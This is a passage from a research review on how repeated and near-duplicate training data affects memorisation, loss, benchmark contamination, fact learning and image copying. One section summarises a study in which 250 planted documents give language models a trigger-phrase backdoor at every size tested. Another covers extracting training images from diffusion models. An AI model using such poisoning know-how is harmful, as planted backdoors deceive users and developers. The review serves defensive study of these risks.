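In every run of the fuzzy-duplicate experiment, the training data included one exact copy of the canary. Liu and colleagues instead deleted every exact copy of the sequences they tested, and the retrained models still completed up to 40% of them. They deleted 76,648 sequences for the smallest model and 175,813 for the largest, and the share that the models could still complete was fairly stable across model sizes.

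The program deleted only exact matches, so near-copies remained. A model trained on near-copies can learn a passage that none of them contains. Suppose there are 100 near-copies of a 50-token passage, each with two tokens changed at random positions. At each position, about 96 of the 100 still have the original token, so it is the most common continuation at every step, and greedy decoding can produce the original passage word for word. If all 100 copies had the same two changes, the model would be more likely to produce the changed version.

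Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the deletion experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family. The model completed 74.4% of the sequences, although none appeared verbatim in its training data. They trained it on 210 billion tokens, about six times as many as Liu and colleagues used, so more near-copies of each sequence may have remained. The model and data source also differed, and comparing the two figures alone cannot establish which difference mattered.

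As Liu and colleagues shortened the run of tokens that counted as a match from 50 to 20, 10 and then 5, the share of sequences that the models could complete fell steadily to about 1%. In an example from Liu's slides, a model can still continue a famous line about a deeply rooted dream after exact deletion. After the five-token filter, it gets the line wrong but still continues "Part I, Part II, Part III" with "Part IV".

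Three checks supported this interpretation. As the filter became stricter, GPT-2 XL and a new model trained on a separate part of the dataset could each also complete a growing share of the remaining sequences, and another language model judged more of them to be simple patterns. However, a five-token filter can still miss influential near-copies. The canaries with 20 tokens removed at regular intervals would pass it, and they had a ρ of 0.38.

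Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, teaching models texts that were too recent to have been in their training data. The three main targets were part of a newspaper article, a social media post and part of a company blog post, each about 250 tokens long. They produced up to 2,000 altered versions of each target and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on these versions.

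Most models failed to join together 25-token excerpts surrounded by random tokens. But when random tokens replaced half of the text, at different positions each time, even the smallest model reproduced the target word for word. This is consistent with the low ρ of heavily altered copies, because there were so many of them. The lowest ρ for copies with half their tokens replaced was 0.13, so 1,000 versions would count as at least 130 exact copies if their effects added up.

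The result also shows a weakness in Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves the same few tokens out of the loss in every exact copy of a passage. The method can leave out different tokens in near-copies, so a model can learn from one version the tokens left out of the loss in another.

Random capitalisation was also effective, although "string" and "stRing", for example, can consist of entirely different tokens. The models reproduced the target text, sometimes with the capitals still mixed up. Shared tokens can hardly explain this, but the models didn't need much grasp of meaning either, because the spelling is the same. They had probably learned in their original training that the two forms are the same word. A weaker model might not have learned this, and in Kazdan and colleagues' experiment the weaker models' gradients changed most with capitalisation. Whether an altered text acts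 as a near-copy therefore depends partly on the model.

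## What repeated data costs in general performance

Training on a passage for the hundredth time takes as much computation as training on a new one. The experiments described so far measured what a model retains of the repeated text. Other researchers have measured how repetition affects the model's performance on everything else, usually through its loss on text held out of training.

Researchers use two designs to study how repeated data affects general performance. In the first, they repeat a small part of the data many times and use the rest once, much as happens when duplicates remain in a web dataset. In the second, they repeat the whole dataset for several epochs, as a developer might after running out of new text.

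### A small part of the data, repeated many times

The first design comes from Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained models of various sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text used once and 10% from a small subset repeated to fill that share. The subset could be 1% of the training tokens repeated 10 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times, so the repeated share stayed at 10% while the subset's size and the number of repeats changed.

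Repeating data did the most harm at an intermediate number of repeats. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters had nearly as high a loss as a normally trained model with 340 million. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a smaller one thousands of times, did much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the cause is limited capacity. A model can't memorise a large subset that it sees only a few times, and memorising a tiny one takes up little of its capacity. In between, it can memorise the subset, but only by giving up capacity that it would otherwise use for general prediction. A rough calculation shows why training might favour this exchange. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, and a model half that size about 2.2. If the larger model memorised the repeated 10% perfectly but became as weak as the smaller one on everything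 else, its average training loss would be

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so the training loss improves even though the model gets worse at predicting new text. In the experiments, the damage peaked at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. That fits the explanation, but the researchers did not measure how much of the model's capacity the memorised text used.

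Repetition particularly harmed models' ability to copy from context. When a name occurs twice in a passage, a model can predict the second occurrence from the first. Components called induction heads help by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and making the token that followed it more probable. To test copying, Hernandez and colleagues measured models' loss on a text made of the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. When only 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models did no better on this test than normally trained models a third of their size. But their loss on ordinary text rose no more than it would have with 15% fewer parameters.

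The effect is easy to see in single-layer models. In the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a normally trained model gave "ters" a probability of over 97% after "Pot", while the model trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%. A direct measure of induction heads also fell more than general performance, but only when the share of repeated data was low.

The damage also outlasted the memorisation. A model pretrained on mostly repeated data soon forgot the repeated text when it was fine-tuned on Python code, but it still did worse on Python than a model trained on Python from scratch.

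### How a small rise in loss becomes a third of the compute

Every model in that study received 100 billion tokens, so larger models had fewer tokens per parameter, and the effect of model size is hard to separate from that of having less data per parameter. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead increased the training data with model size. Their main runs used the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages, kept the repeated share at 10% and varied the repeat count from 1 to as many as 20,000.

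A 10% share of repeated data is plausible for a real corpus, since frequently repeated lines made up about 10% of the deduplicated corpus that Wang and colleagues examined. But repeat counts vary widely in real data, whereas every repeated document in this experiment appeared the same number of times.

The number of repeats that hurt performance most fell steeply as model size increased. The table compares the smallest and largest models. Its last row is calculated from the compute loss and the fitted curve below.

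| | 34 million parameters | 344 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.68 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Worst repeat count | About 1,400 | About 155 |
| Size of the repeated subset at that count | 50,000 tokens | 4.5 million tokens |
| Compute lost | 19% | 33% |
| Rise in held-out loss | 0.17 | 0.08 |

Across all model sizes and amounts of training, loss peaked at 1.0% to 4.2% above that of the same model trained without repeats, with a median of 3.1%. The peaks were broad, and loss usually stayed somewhat above the no-repeat level even at the highest repeat counts.

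To express the damage in compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six runs without repeats:

*L*(*C*) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × *C*^(−0.317)

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and 2.365 is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The 344-million-parameter run took about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations, for which the curve gives a loss of 2.929. More compute could remove only the 0.564 above 2.365. Repeating data the most harmful number of times raised that part to about 0.640, and the total loss to 3.005.

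The total loss rose by only 2.6%, but the reducible part rose by 13.5%. Increasing compute by 50% lowers the reducible part by only 12%. According to the curve, a run without repeats would reach a loss of 3.005 with about 0.95 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 67% of the compute actually used. Leaving out the repeated tokens would have removed only about 10% of the training, so at this repeat count, including them was considerably worse than skipping them.

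The 67% is only an estimate. The curve misses some of the six runs by up to 0.015, and an error of that size would move the figure by about five percentage points. Chudnovsky and colleagues also trained only one model for each setting. They conclude that damage grows with model size, which is true if damage is measured in compute, but the rise in loss gets smaller, as the last row of the table shows. Both hold because the curve is flatter for larger models, so a smaller rise in loss corresponds to a larger share of the compute.

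The paper's abstract goes too far on another point. It claims that the most damaging amount of repeated data "grows more quickly than compute". The fitted formulas, with *N* for the number of parameters, are

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × *N*^(−0.96)

worst subset size = 5.49 × 10⁻¹² × *C*^0.93

With an exponent of 0.93, the most damaging subset grows more slowly than compute, becoming 8.5 times as large when compute increases tenfold. But it grows faster than the training data, which becomes only 3.2 times as large if the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. The subset therefore makes up a growing share of the training tokens.

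This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the first formula gives a worst repeat count of 1, meaning no repetition, at about 62 billion parameters. That is 180 times the size of the largest model in the experiment, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula for exact predictions at such sizes. The formula does better closer to the measured range. For 800 million parameters it gives about 66, reasonably close to the roughly 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found with about six times as many tokens per parameter. A simple regression model also shows a peak at intermediate repeat counts, so the effect may not be specific to language models.

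### Several epochs over the whole dataset

Repeating the whole dataset a few times does much less harm. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as training on the same number of new tokens, and later studies still use this result as a reference point. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) worked out when this result holds. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with two kinds of single-epoch run. The run on the same data shows how much the extra epochs helped, and the run on an equal amount of new data shows how much performance was lost by repeating data.

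Suppose a dataset has *U* unique tokens and the model trains on it for *R* epochs, which makes *D* = *RU* tokens in total. Let *U*ₑ be the number of new tokens that would give the same loss in a single epoch. The average value of a repeated token, as a fraction of a new one, is

η = (*U*ₑ − *U*) / (*D* − *U*)

For example, Chai and Xiong trained a model with 59 million parameters for four epochs on 1 billion tokens. η was 0.81, so the 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.43 billion new ones. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained in the same way, η was only 0.59.

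In the main experiments, tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new token. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

*R*꜀ ≈ 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

epochs, or about five at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300. Because η is an average over all the repeated tokens, the last epoch is worth less than half by then.

A second formula gives the cost compared with new data:

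Δ*L* ≈ 0.0203 × *z*^1.07, where *z* = (*R* − 1) × *N* / *U*

The increase in loss, Δ*L*, is in bits per byte, which measures loss per unit of text rather than per token. At 20 tokens per parameter, four epochs leave five unique tokens per parameter, so *z* is 3/5 and Δ*L* is about 0.012. Sixteen epochs leave only 1.25, so *z* is 12 and Δ*L* is about 0.29. Four times as many epochs therefore increase Δ*L* about 25 times, which explains why four epochs can look almost harmless.

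With enough repetition, further training makes a model worse. About a quarter of the multi-epoch runs that had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single-epoch run on the same data.

### Whether larger models tolerate less repetition

Earlier studies disagreed about this, and Chai and Xiong trace the disagreement to what each study held constant as the models grew. They ran three kinds of experiments.

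| Held constant | Result as models grow |
|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | The best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
| Unique tokens per parameter | On web text, the best number stays between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Total tokens per parameter, with half the training on a subset seen eight times | From 45 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the cost falls by a third on web text and a fifth on code |

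The formula for *z* explains the direction of all three results. With a fixed dataset, *N*/*U* grows with the model, and repetition harms performance more. If the dataset grows in proportion to the model, *N*/*U* stays nearly the same. It falls slightly because *N* in this formula includes the table of token embeddings, which makes up a smaller share of a large model. A larger model therefore needs fewer epochs only if the amount of unique text stays the same.

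The same reasoning helps to interpret an experiment by Kazdan and colleagues, who trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio. They drew documents at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The smallest models did about as well as usual even with small pools, but the larger ones fell increasingly far behind models trained on practically unlimited data. A developer who tested only small models on a limited pool would therefore overestimate how well a large one would perform.

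This result does not show that the same number of repeats harms a larger model more, because the larger models also saw more repeats. A model ten times larger trained on ten times as many tokens from the same pool, so it saw each document about ten times as often. Combined with the tenfold increase in parameters, this raised *z* about a hundredfold. Kazdan and colleagues still predicted the final losses with an average error of 0.77%, using a formula based only on compute and pool size, combined with the loss of the runs on unlimited data.

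### Order and type of text

The order of repeats can matter more than their number. Chai and Xiong split a dataset into shards and trained models on each shard several times in a row before moving to the next. This raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with the same number of ordinary epochs, while shuffling the shards within each epoch changed it by less than 0.01. Consecutive repetition also almost removed the difference in loss between training text and unseen text, presumably because the models forgot earlier shards while training on later ones. A small difference therefore does not show that repetition did little harm.

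In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested how the best repeat count varies by domain. They mixed repeated text from one domain with web text that appeared once, and measured the loss on unseen text from that domain. The best count was 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. Each further repeat replaced web text, so these counts partly reflect the benefit of a larger share of domain text.

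They therefore ran a second comparison that kept the domain's share fixed and replaced new text from that domain with repeated text. For mathematics, four repeats of a smaller set were almost as good as four times as much unique text. For Wikipedia, two repeats did slight damage, and more did clear damage. The four-epoch rule is an average that can be wrong for a particular kind of text. When Li and colleagues repeated mathematical text up to four times in this way, the loss on scientific papers and news hardly changed, so most of the damage was confined to the repeated domain.

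The two studies appear to disagree about which text tolerates repetition. Li and colleagues found that the best number of repeats was higher for domains with a lower final loss, with a correlation of −0.944. Chai and Xiong found that repetition did more harm on sources with lower entropy. A small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum after 16 epochs on code, but had not risen after 16 epochs on books.

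However, the two measures of predictability differ. Chai and Xiong's entropy depends only on how often each token occurs, while the final loss also depends on how well context predicts the next token. Li and colleagues had only four domains and mixed each with web text, whereas Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone. Neither correlation can safely be used to choose a repeat count in a new domain. It is better to test several counts on a small model with the same number of tokens per parameter, as Li and colleagues suggest, because the best count rose only slightly with model size.

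The learning rate also affects how many repeats it takes to harm performance. When Li and colleagues began lowering it earlier in training, the loss started to rise after fewer repeats. They suggest that a low learning rate lets the model fit repeated examples more closely. This would be consistent with Hubble's result on late copies, which appeared when the learning rate was lowest.

### Fine-tuning on reasoning traces

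Repeating a small dataset clearly beats using more data in one common setting, the fine-tuning of a pretrained model on long reasoning traces. These traces are worked solutions that can run to thousands of tokens and usually come from another model. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares many epochs on few traces with one epoch on many. Each run in the table below had 51,200 parameter updates. Accuracy is averaged over two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions.

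| Epochs | Different traces | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

The researchers chose each model's learning rate by testing one epoch on the full 51,200 traces, which should have favoured that setting. Repeating traces still gave much better results, although the smallest model's performance declined after eight epochs. Repetition helped even when all the traces ended in wrong answers. Olmo3-7B also retained more general knowledge after many epochs on 200 traces than after one epoch on a larger set with the same number of updates.

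Kopiczko and colleagues' result does not contradict the pretraining studies, because it concerns accuracy rather than loss. The loss on unseen traces rose substantially with more epochs, so repetition did harm here too by the usual measure of pretraining. But accuracy depends on whether the model reaches a correct answer, which it can do in completely different wording from the unseen traces.

The models also had less to learn, because they already had general knowledge from pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. The models did have to learn to end their outputs. After one epoch, only 24% of outputs ended before the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. A large part of the improvement probably comes from this change, since a model that never reaches an answer can't get it right. The researchers did not find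 a full explanation for the improvement.

More unique data still helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. In a separate experiment with traces from a stronger model, 16 epochs on 400 traces gave 26.1% accuracy, and 16 epochs on 1,600 traces gave 35.5%. Repetition is the better use of a fixed amount of training, but it does not replace new data when a developer can train for longer.

Accuracy stopped improving at about the time the models had memorised the training traces. After 32 epochs, the most probable next token matched the training text at nearly every position in the traces the researchers checked. Greedy decoding from the original prompt would then reproduce much or all of a trace word for word, so a developer who fine-tunes this way should assume that users can extract the training examples.

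## How repeated text changes a model's answers

A few thousand test questions are a tiny share of a training set, so they barely change a model's average loss. The Hubble models trained with inserted texts did about as well on general evaluations as those trained without. But repetition can change particular answers, which matters if the questions belong to a benchmark or concern a fact that users will ask about.

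### Test questions in the training data

Wei and colleagues inserted items from several benchmarks into Hubble's training data, each with its correct answer. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on items from PopQA (short factual questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The models began to recall Wikipedia passages word for word only at about 16 copies. Choosing an option is easier than reciting a passage, because a small rise in probability can put the right option ahead of the others.

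The models learned the answers to the test items they were trained on, but on unseen questions of the same kind they did no better than models trained without any test items, apart from small gains on PopQA and in some ways of scoring HellaSwag. They did worse on WinoGrande and in other HellaSwag settings.

A WinoGrande item is a sentence with a gap and two candidate words. Each item has a twin in which a small change reverses the answer. For example, in "The vase did not fit in the box because the ___ was too large", the answer is "vase", but if "large" becomes "small", the answer is "box". Wei and colleagues inserted only one item from each pair into the training data, and the models did worse on the twins than on unrelated unseen items. The twin is a near-duplicate of a memorised item, so the model probably gives the memorised answer, which is wrong for the twin.

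Accuracy also fell as the number of copies increased when the training data contained WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions but the test used completed sentences. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers from a handful of leaked items but not learn a task from them. This would explain the lack of improvement, but not the drop in accuracy.

Near-copies in the training data can also raise test scores. Many items in ELLie, a test of sentences that leave words out, share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows. The random draw gave such items different repeat counts, so some "unseen" items had near-copies in the training data. Models trained with the insertions scored above 50% on these items, while models trained without them scored near zero.

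### What leaked questions do to a benchmark score

Suppose a share *r* of a benchmark has leaked, and the model would otherwise have answered a share *a* of the leaked questions correctly. If it memorises all their answers, its score rises by

*r* × (1 − *a*)

In a 2026 thesis, Wei simulated this with the 8B Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each simulated test had 500 questions, 30% of them leaked. Wei treated the score of the model trained without insertions as correct. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square over 1,000 tests) on the MMLU benchmark.

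| Copies of each leaked question | Which questions leaked | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 1.8 |
| 16 | Random | 6.4 |
| 64 or 256 | Random | 13.1 |
| 64 or 256 | Easy for the clean model | 0.5 |
| 64 or 256 | Hard for the clean model | 29.2 |

The clean model scored about 54% on MMLU in a separate evaluation, so the formula gives a maximum of 13.8 points for random leaks, and 13.1 is close to that. If only hard questions leak, *a* is near zero and the maximum is 30 points. The same amount of leakage therefore affects benchmarks very differently. With 64 or 256 copies of random questions, the error was 24.0 points on PopQA but only 4.6 on WinoGrande.

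Giving less weight to questions that a membership test flags as leaked reduced the 13.1-point error to 6.4. This works less well when hard questions have leaked, because the remaining test is too easy. Wei's most effective method for random leaks at high repeat counts instead gives each question the score

*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *y*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the question leaked, and *q* is the probability that the model would have answered correctly without the leak, estimated with the help of a second language model. The result *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This correction reduced the error from 13.1 to 1.8 points for random leaks and from 29.2 to 15.4 for hard ones. It did not help with single copies, which membership tests barely detect.

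To calibrate *p*, a developer has to insert some test questions into the training data, though ten may be enough. The simulation covers only exact copies, so we don't know how well the correction works for reworded questions.

### When a model can use a fact it has memorised

A model can also memorise a sentence without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences that gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

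| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One fixed text | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

The model trained on fixed texts memorised them almost perfectly but answered few questions correctly. Most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the texts. More repetition did not help, since a larger model still failed after 1,350 passes over the data.

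To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on fixed texts, the classifier predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned that a person with this birth date, university and subject works at this company, and a question that gives only the name lacks those cues. When the model had been trained on five varied and shuffled versions, the classifier could predict nearly all the details soon after the name. This agrees with the name-only results of Hubble's 8B paraphrase model.

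A model can learn to answer questions about people without seeing varied biographies of them. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, a model given only one version of each biography correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one.

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) separates the effect of rewording facts from the effect of seeing requests for them. The test covered 300 facts that appeared in the training data only as statements. When no other facts appeared as requests, the model never answered a list-style prompt correctly. When 5% of the target facts, none of them among the 300, appeared in five request forms, it answered correctly 38% of the time, even though the list style was not one of the five.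 With 20%, it answered correctly 74% of the time. With paraphrased statements of 5% of the facts, it did so only 0.3% of the time. Rewording a statement therefore helps much less if the model has never learned how people ask for such facts.

### Paraphrases, explanations and exact repeats

Paraphrases have a smaller advantage in models that have already had ordinary pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects. A model received either the same passage ten times or ten different wordings of it, 100 updates apart. Exact copies raised the probability of the correct phrase more, even in reworded test sentences, but these gains faded faster. By 2,000 updates, the gains from the two methods were similar.

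In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text used for each update. In their experiments, paraphrases helped only when batches were small. They also tried a stronger kind of variation, using a language model to turn recent research papers, court opinions and medical case reports into blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. The table shows results for a 7B model under conditions close to its original pretraining. The amount of relevant text is the same in each of the last three rows.

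| Added text | Log-probability of the original's phrases | Multiple choice, stated facts | Multiple choice, inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Blogs, textbooks and questions only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

A model trained on repeated copies of the original predicted its exact phrases better than one trained only on the new texts, but answered questions less well. Copying is unlikely to explain the better answers, because the new texts contained the correct phrases less often than the original did. The new texts also added explanations and context, so the gain did not come from varied wording alone. A 1B model benefited little from the new texts.

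*FictionalQA*, by Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), shows a similar difference between memorising text and answering questions about it. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented events, described either in structured fact sheets or in documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Models trained on the fact sheets memorised them almost immediately but improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events, while those trained on the varied documents improved most.

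This comparison does not isolate the effect of variety, because there were far fewer fact sheets and the models saw each one more often. Accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events that were missing from the training documents, so some of the improvement must have come from learning what the invented documents were generally like.

### Repeating the fact instead of answering

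A model trained on one repeated statement may give that statement in reply to a question that needs a different answer. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, including that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One question asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model that replies only that the metal melts below −10 °C has repeated the fact correctly but has not answered the question about the vessel.

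Lenient grading accepted such replies, but strict grading did not. The two scores differed by 26 to 28 percentage points after training on a repeated statement, and by 3 to 4 points after training on 24 varied examples. Some of the varied examples included consequences of the fact, but training on a set that left out these consequences still reduced the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

Direct evidence on the variety of a model's output is weaker. O'Neill and colleagues also compared eight training methods with repeated statements. One produced a model that gave only repetitive output, and they excluded that model from the results. Such a collapse can therefore happen, but they did not measure how varied the other models' outputs were.

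Repeated statements also interfered with facts the models had learned earlier. After learning 20 facts one at a time, the models correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if every fact had been taught with a repeated statement, and 46% if every fact had been taught with varied examples. Changing the format of the later facts from repeated to varied improved accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while changing the earlier fact's own format had no clear effect.

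Models trained on repeated statements partly retained earlier facts. In 54 cases, a model failed every question about an earlier fact but typically kept 69% of the increase in log-probability for the statement of that fact.

### Number of copies or share of the data

In Hubble, the same number of copies had less effect in a larger training set, which suggests that a text's share of the data matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, and an attacker may be able to create one by planting documents where developers collect training data. In the main experiment, the planted documents taught models to produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

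Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion to model size. The backdoor did not work with 100 planted documents, but it worked at every size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Fine-tuning experiments with a different backdoor gave a similar result, even when the researchers increased the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

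Model size may explain part of the disagreement with Hubble. Larger models learn from fewer copies, which could offset the dilution from more data. But Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of data, and the same number of planted documents worked about equally well. Each model's size stayed fixed in these comparisons, so a change in size cannot have offset the dilution over that fourfold range.

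The two experiments also required models to learn different things. The planted documents had different opening text and different gibberish, so the model only had to learn a short association: gibberish follows the trigger. Reciting one of Hubble's 1,000-character book passages requires a long series of correct predictions. Ordinary text probably contains the trigger very rarely, so further training may do little to overwrite the association. Another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, weakened only slowly when the model was trained on clean data.

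The choice of measure could also hide dilution. Hubble's membership test identified texts with 256 copies perfectly even after training on 500 billion tokens, so a study that used only that test and that repeat count would have found no dilution either. Souly and colleagues counted a backdoor as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase was over 200. Any effect of dilution would be easiest to see between 100 and 250 documents, where the backdoor starts to work, but they tested no numbers in that range.

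Developers therefore can't rely on a larger training set to make planted documents harmless, even though it weakens memorisation of ordinary passages. However, Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones might require more planted documents. They also did not establish whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the safety training that usually follows.

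## Duplicated images and captions in image generators

In an image generator, a caption can work much like the trigger phrase of a backdoor. Some prompts make the model produce a particular training image regardless of the random noise it starts from. Whether this happens depends on both how often the image appeared in training and its captions.

### The first searches for copied images

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) published early evidence of such copying in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*. They took 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million LAION images, generated one picture from each with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and searched that set for the closest match to each picture. They counted any object or background that appeared identically in a training image as copying, even if the rest of the picture was new, such as a copied sofa below a new painting. About 170 pictures,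 or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to a training image, and copying was common above that level.

None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption was the prompt. Instead, phrases in the captions led the model to produce other images. For example, prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, so it must have missed many copies. But the 12 million images searched were also in the data used for the last rounds of training. They may therefore have been easier to copy than the rest, since Hubble's models best retained texts whose copies appeared late in training.

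The closest matches (similarity above 0.5) had 34.1 copies each on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image from the set. This suggests that repetition matters, but the copy counts cover only 1,000 generated pictures. If 1.88% of those were close matches, the average of 34.1 comes from about 19 images.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the model's 160 million training images. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated images because the model was most likely to copy those, then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in all. Different random noise normally leads to different pictures, so they flagged a caption for possible copying if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical.

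To decide whether a flagged picture matched a training image, they measured the distance

√( Σ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² / *d* )

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are corresponding pixel values in the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the number of values. The researchers counted a distance of up to 0.15 as extraction. For comparison, saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. By this measure they recovered 94 training images, and checking the 1,000 most suspicious pictures by eye brought the total to 109. More than half of these were photographs of a recognisable person.

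That is about one in 3,200 of the images tested. The rate for a random training image is presumably much lower, because the sample contained only heavily duplicated images. But 109 is a minimum, because the search left out 99.8% of the training images, used only the original captions as prompts, and did not count pictures that copied only a single object.

Choosing duplicated images also makes the link between duplication and copying look stronger than it may be. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates, but images with few copies were very unlikely to be in the sample. To look for copying without duplication, Nasr and colleagues tried the 10,000 training images that were least like any others and extracted none of them from Stable Diffusion. From Imagen, a larger Google model trained for longer on less data, they extracted 3 of the 500 images they tried, all unique in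 its training set.

Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues contrast this 2.3% with the much lower rate for Stable Diffusion, but that rate comes from the 350,000 most duplicated images, which have fewer copies on average than the top 1,000. The result for unique images is better evidence that Imagen memorised more.

Captions from the training data may also trigger more copying than ordinary prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) therefore ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1.2% of the generated images had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to one of 400 million training images. Some of these were false matches between images with plain textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the dataset, so it may have missed other matches.

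### Why a fixed caption makes copying more likely

A model can fail to memorise an image that has hundreds of copies in its training data. Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images in a part of LAION and gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 captions from each group. The model closely copied images from some groups, but only where the captions within the group were also similar. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* similarly reports that images the model copied exactly were more likely than other heavily duplicated images to have duplicated captions.

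To test the effect of captions directly, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images. In some runs, they made certain images five times as likely to come up in training, either with the same caption each time or with varied captions written by a captioning model. In others, they gave every image 20 extra captions and picked one at random each time. They then found the closest training image for each of 4,000 generated pictures. The table shows the 95th percentile of similarity between the generated pictures and their closest training images.

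| Training data | Similarity |
|---|---|
| No extra copies, original captions | 0.638 |
| Extra copies, same caption each time | 0.663 |
| Extra copies, varied captions | 0.576 |
| No extra copies, 21 captions for every image | 0.420 |
| Extra copies, 21 captions for every image | 0.470 |

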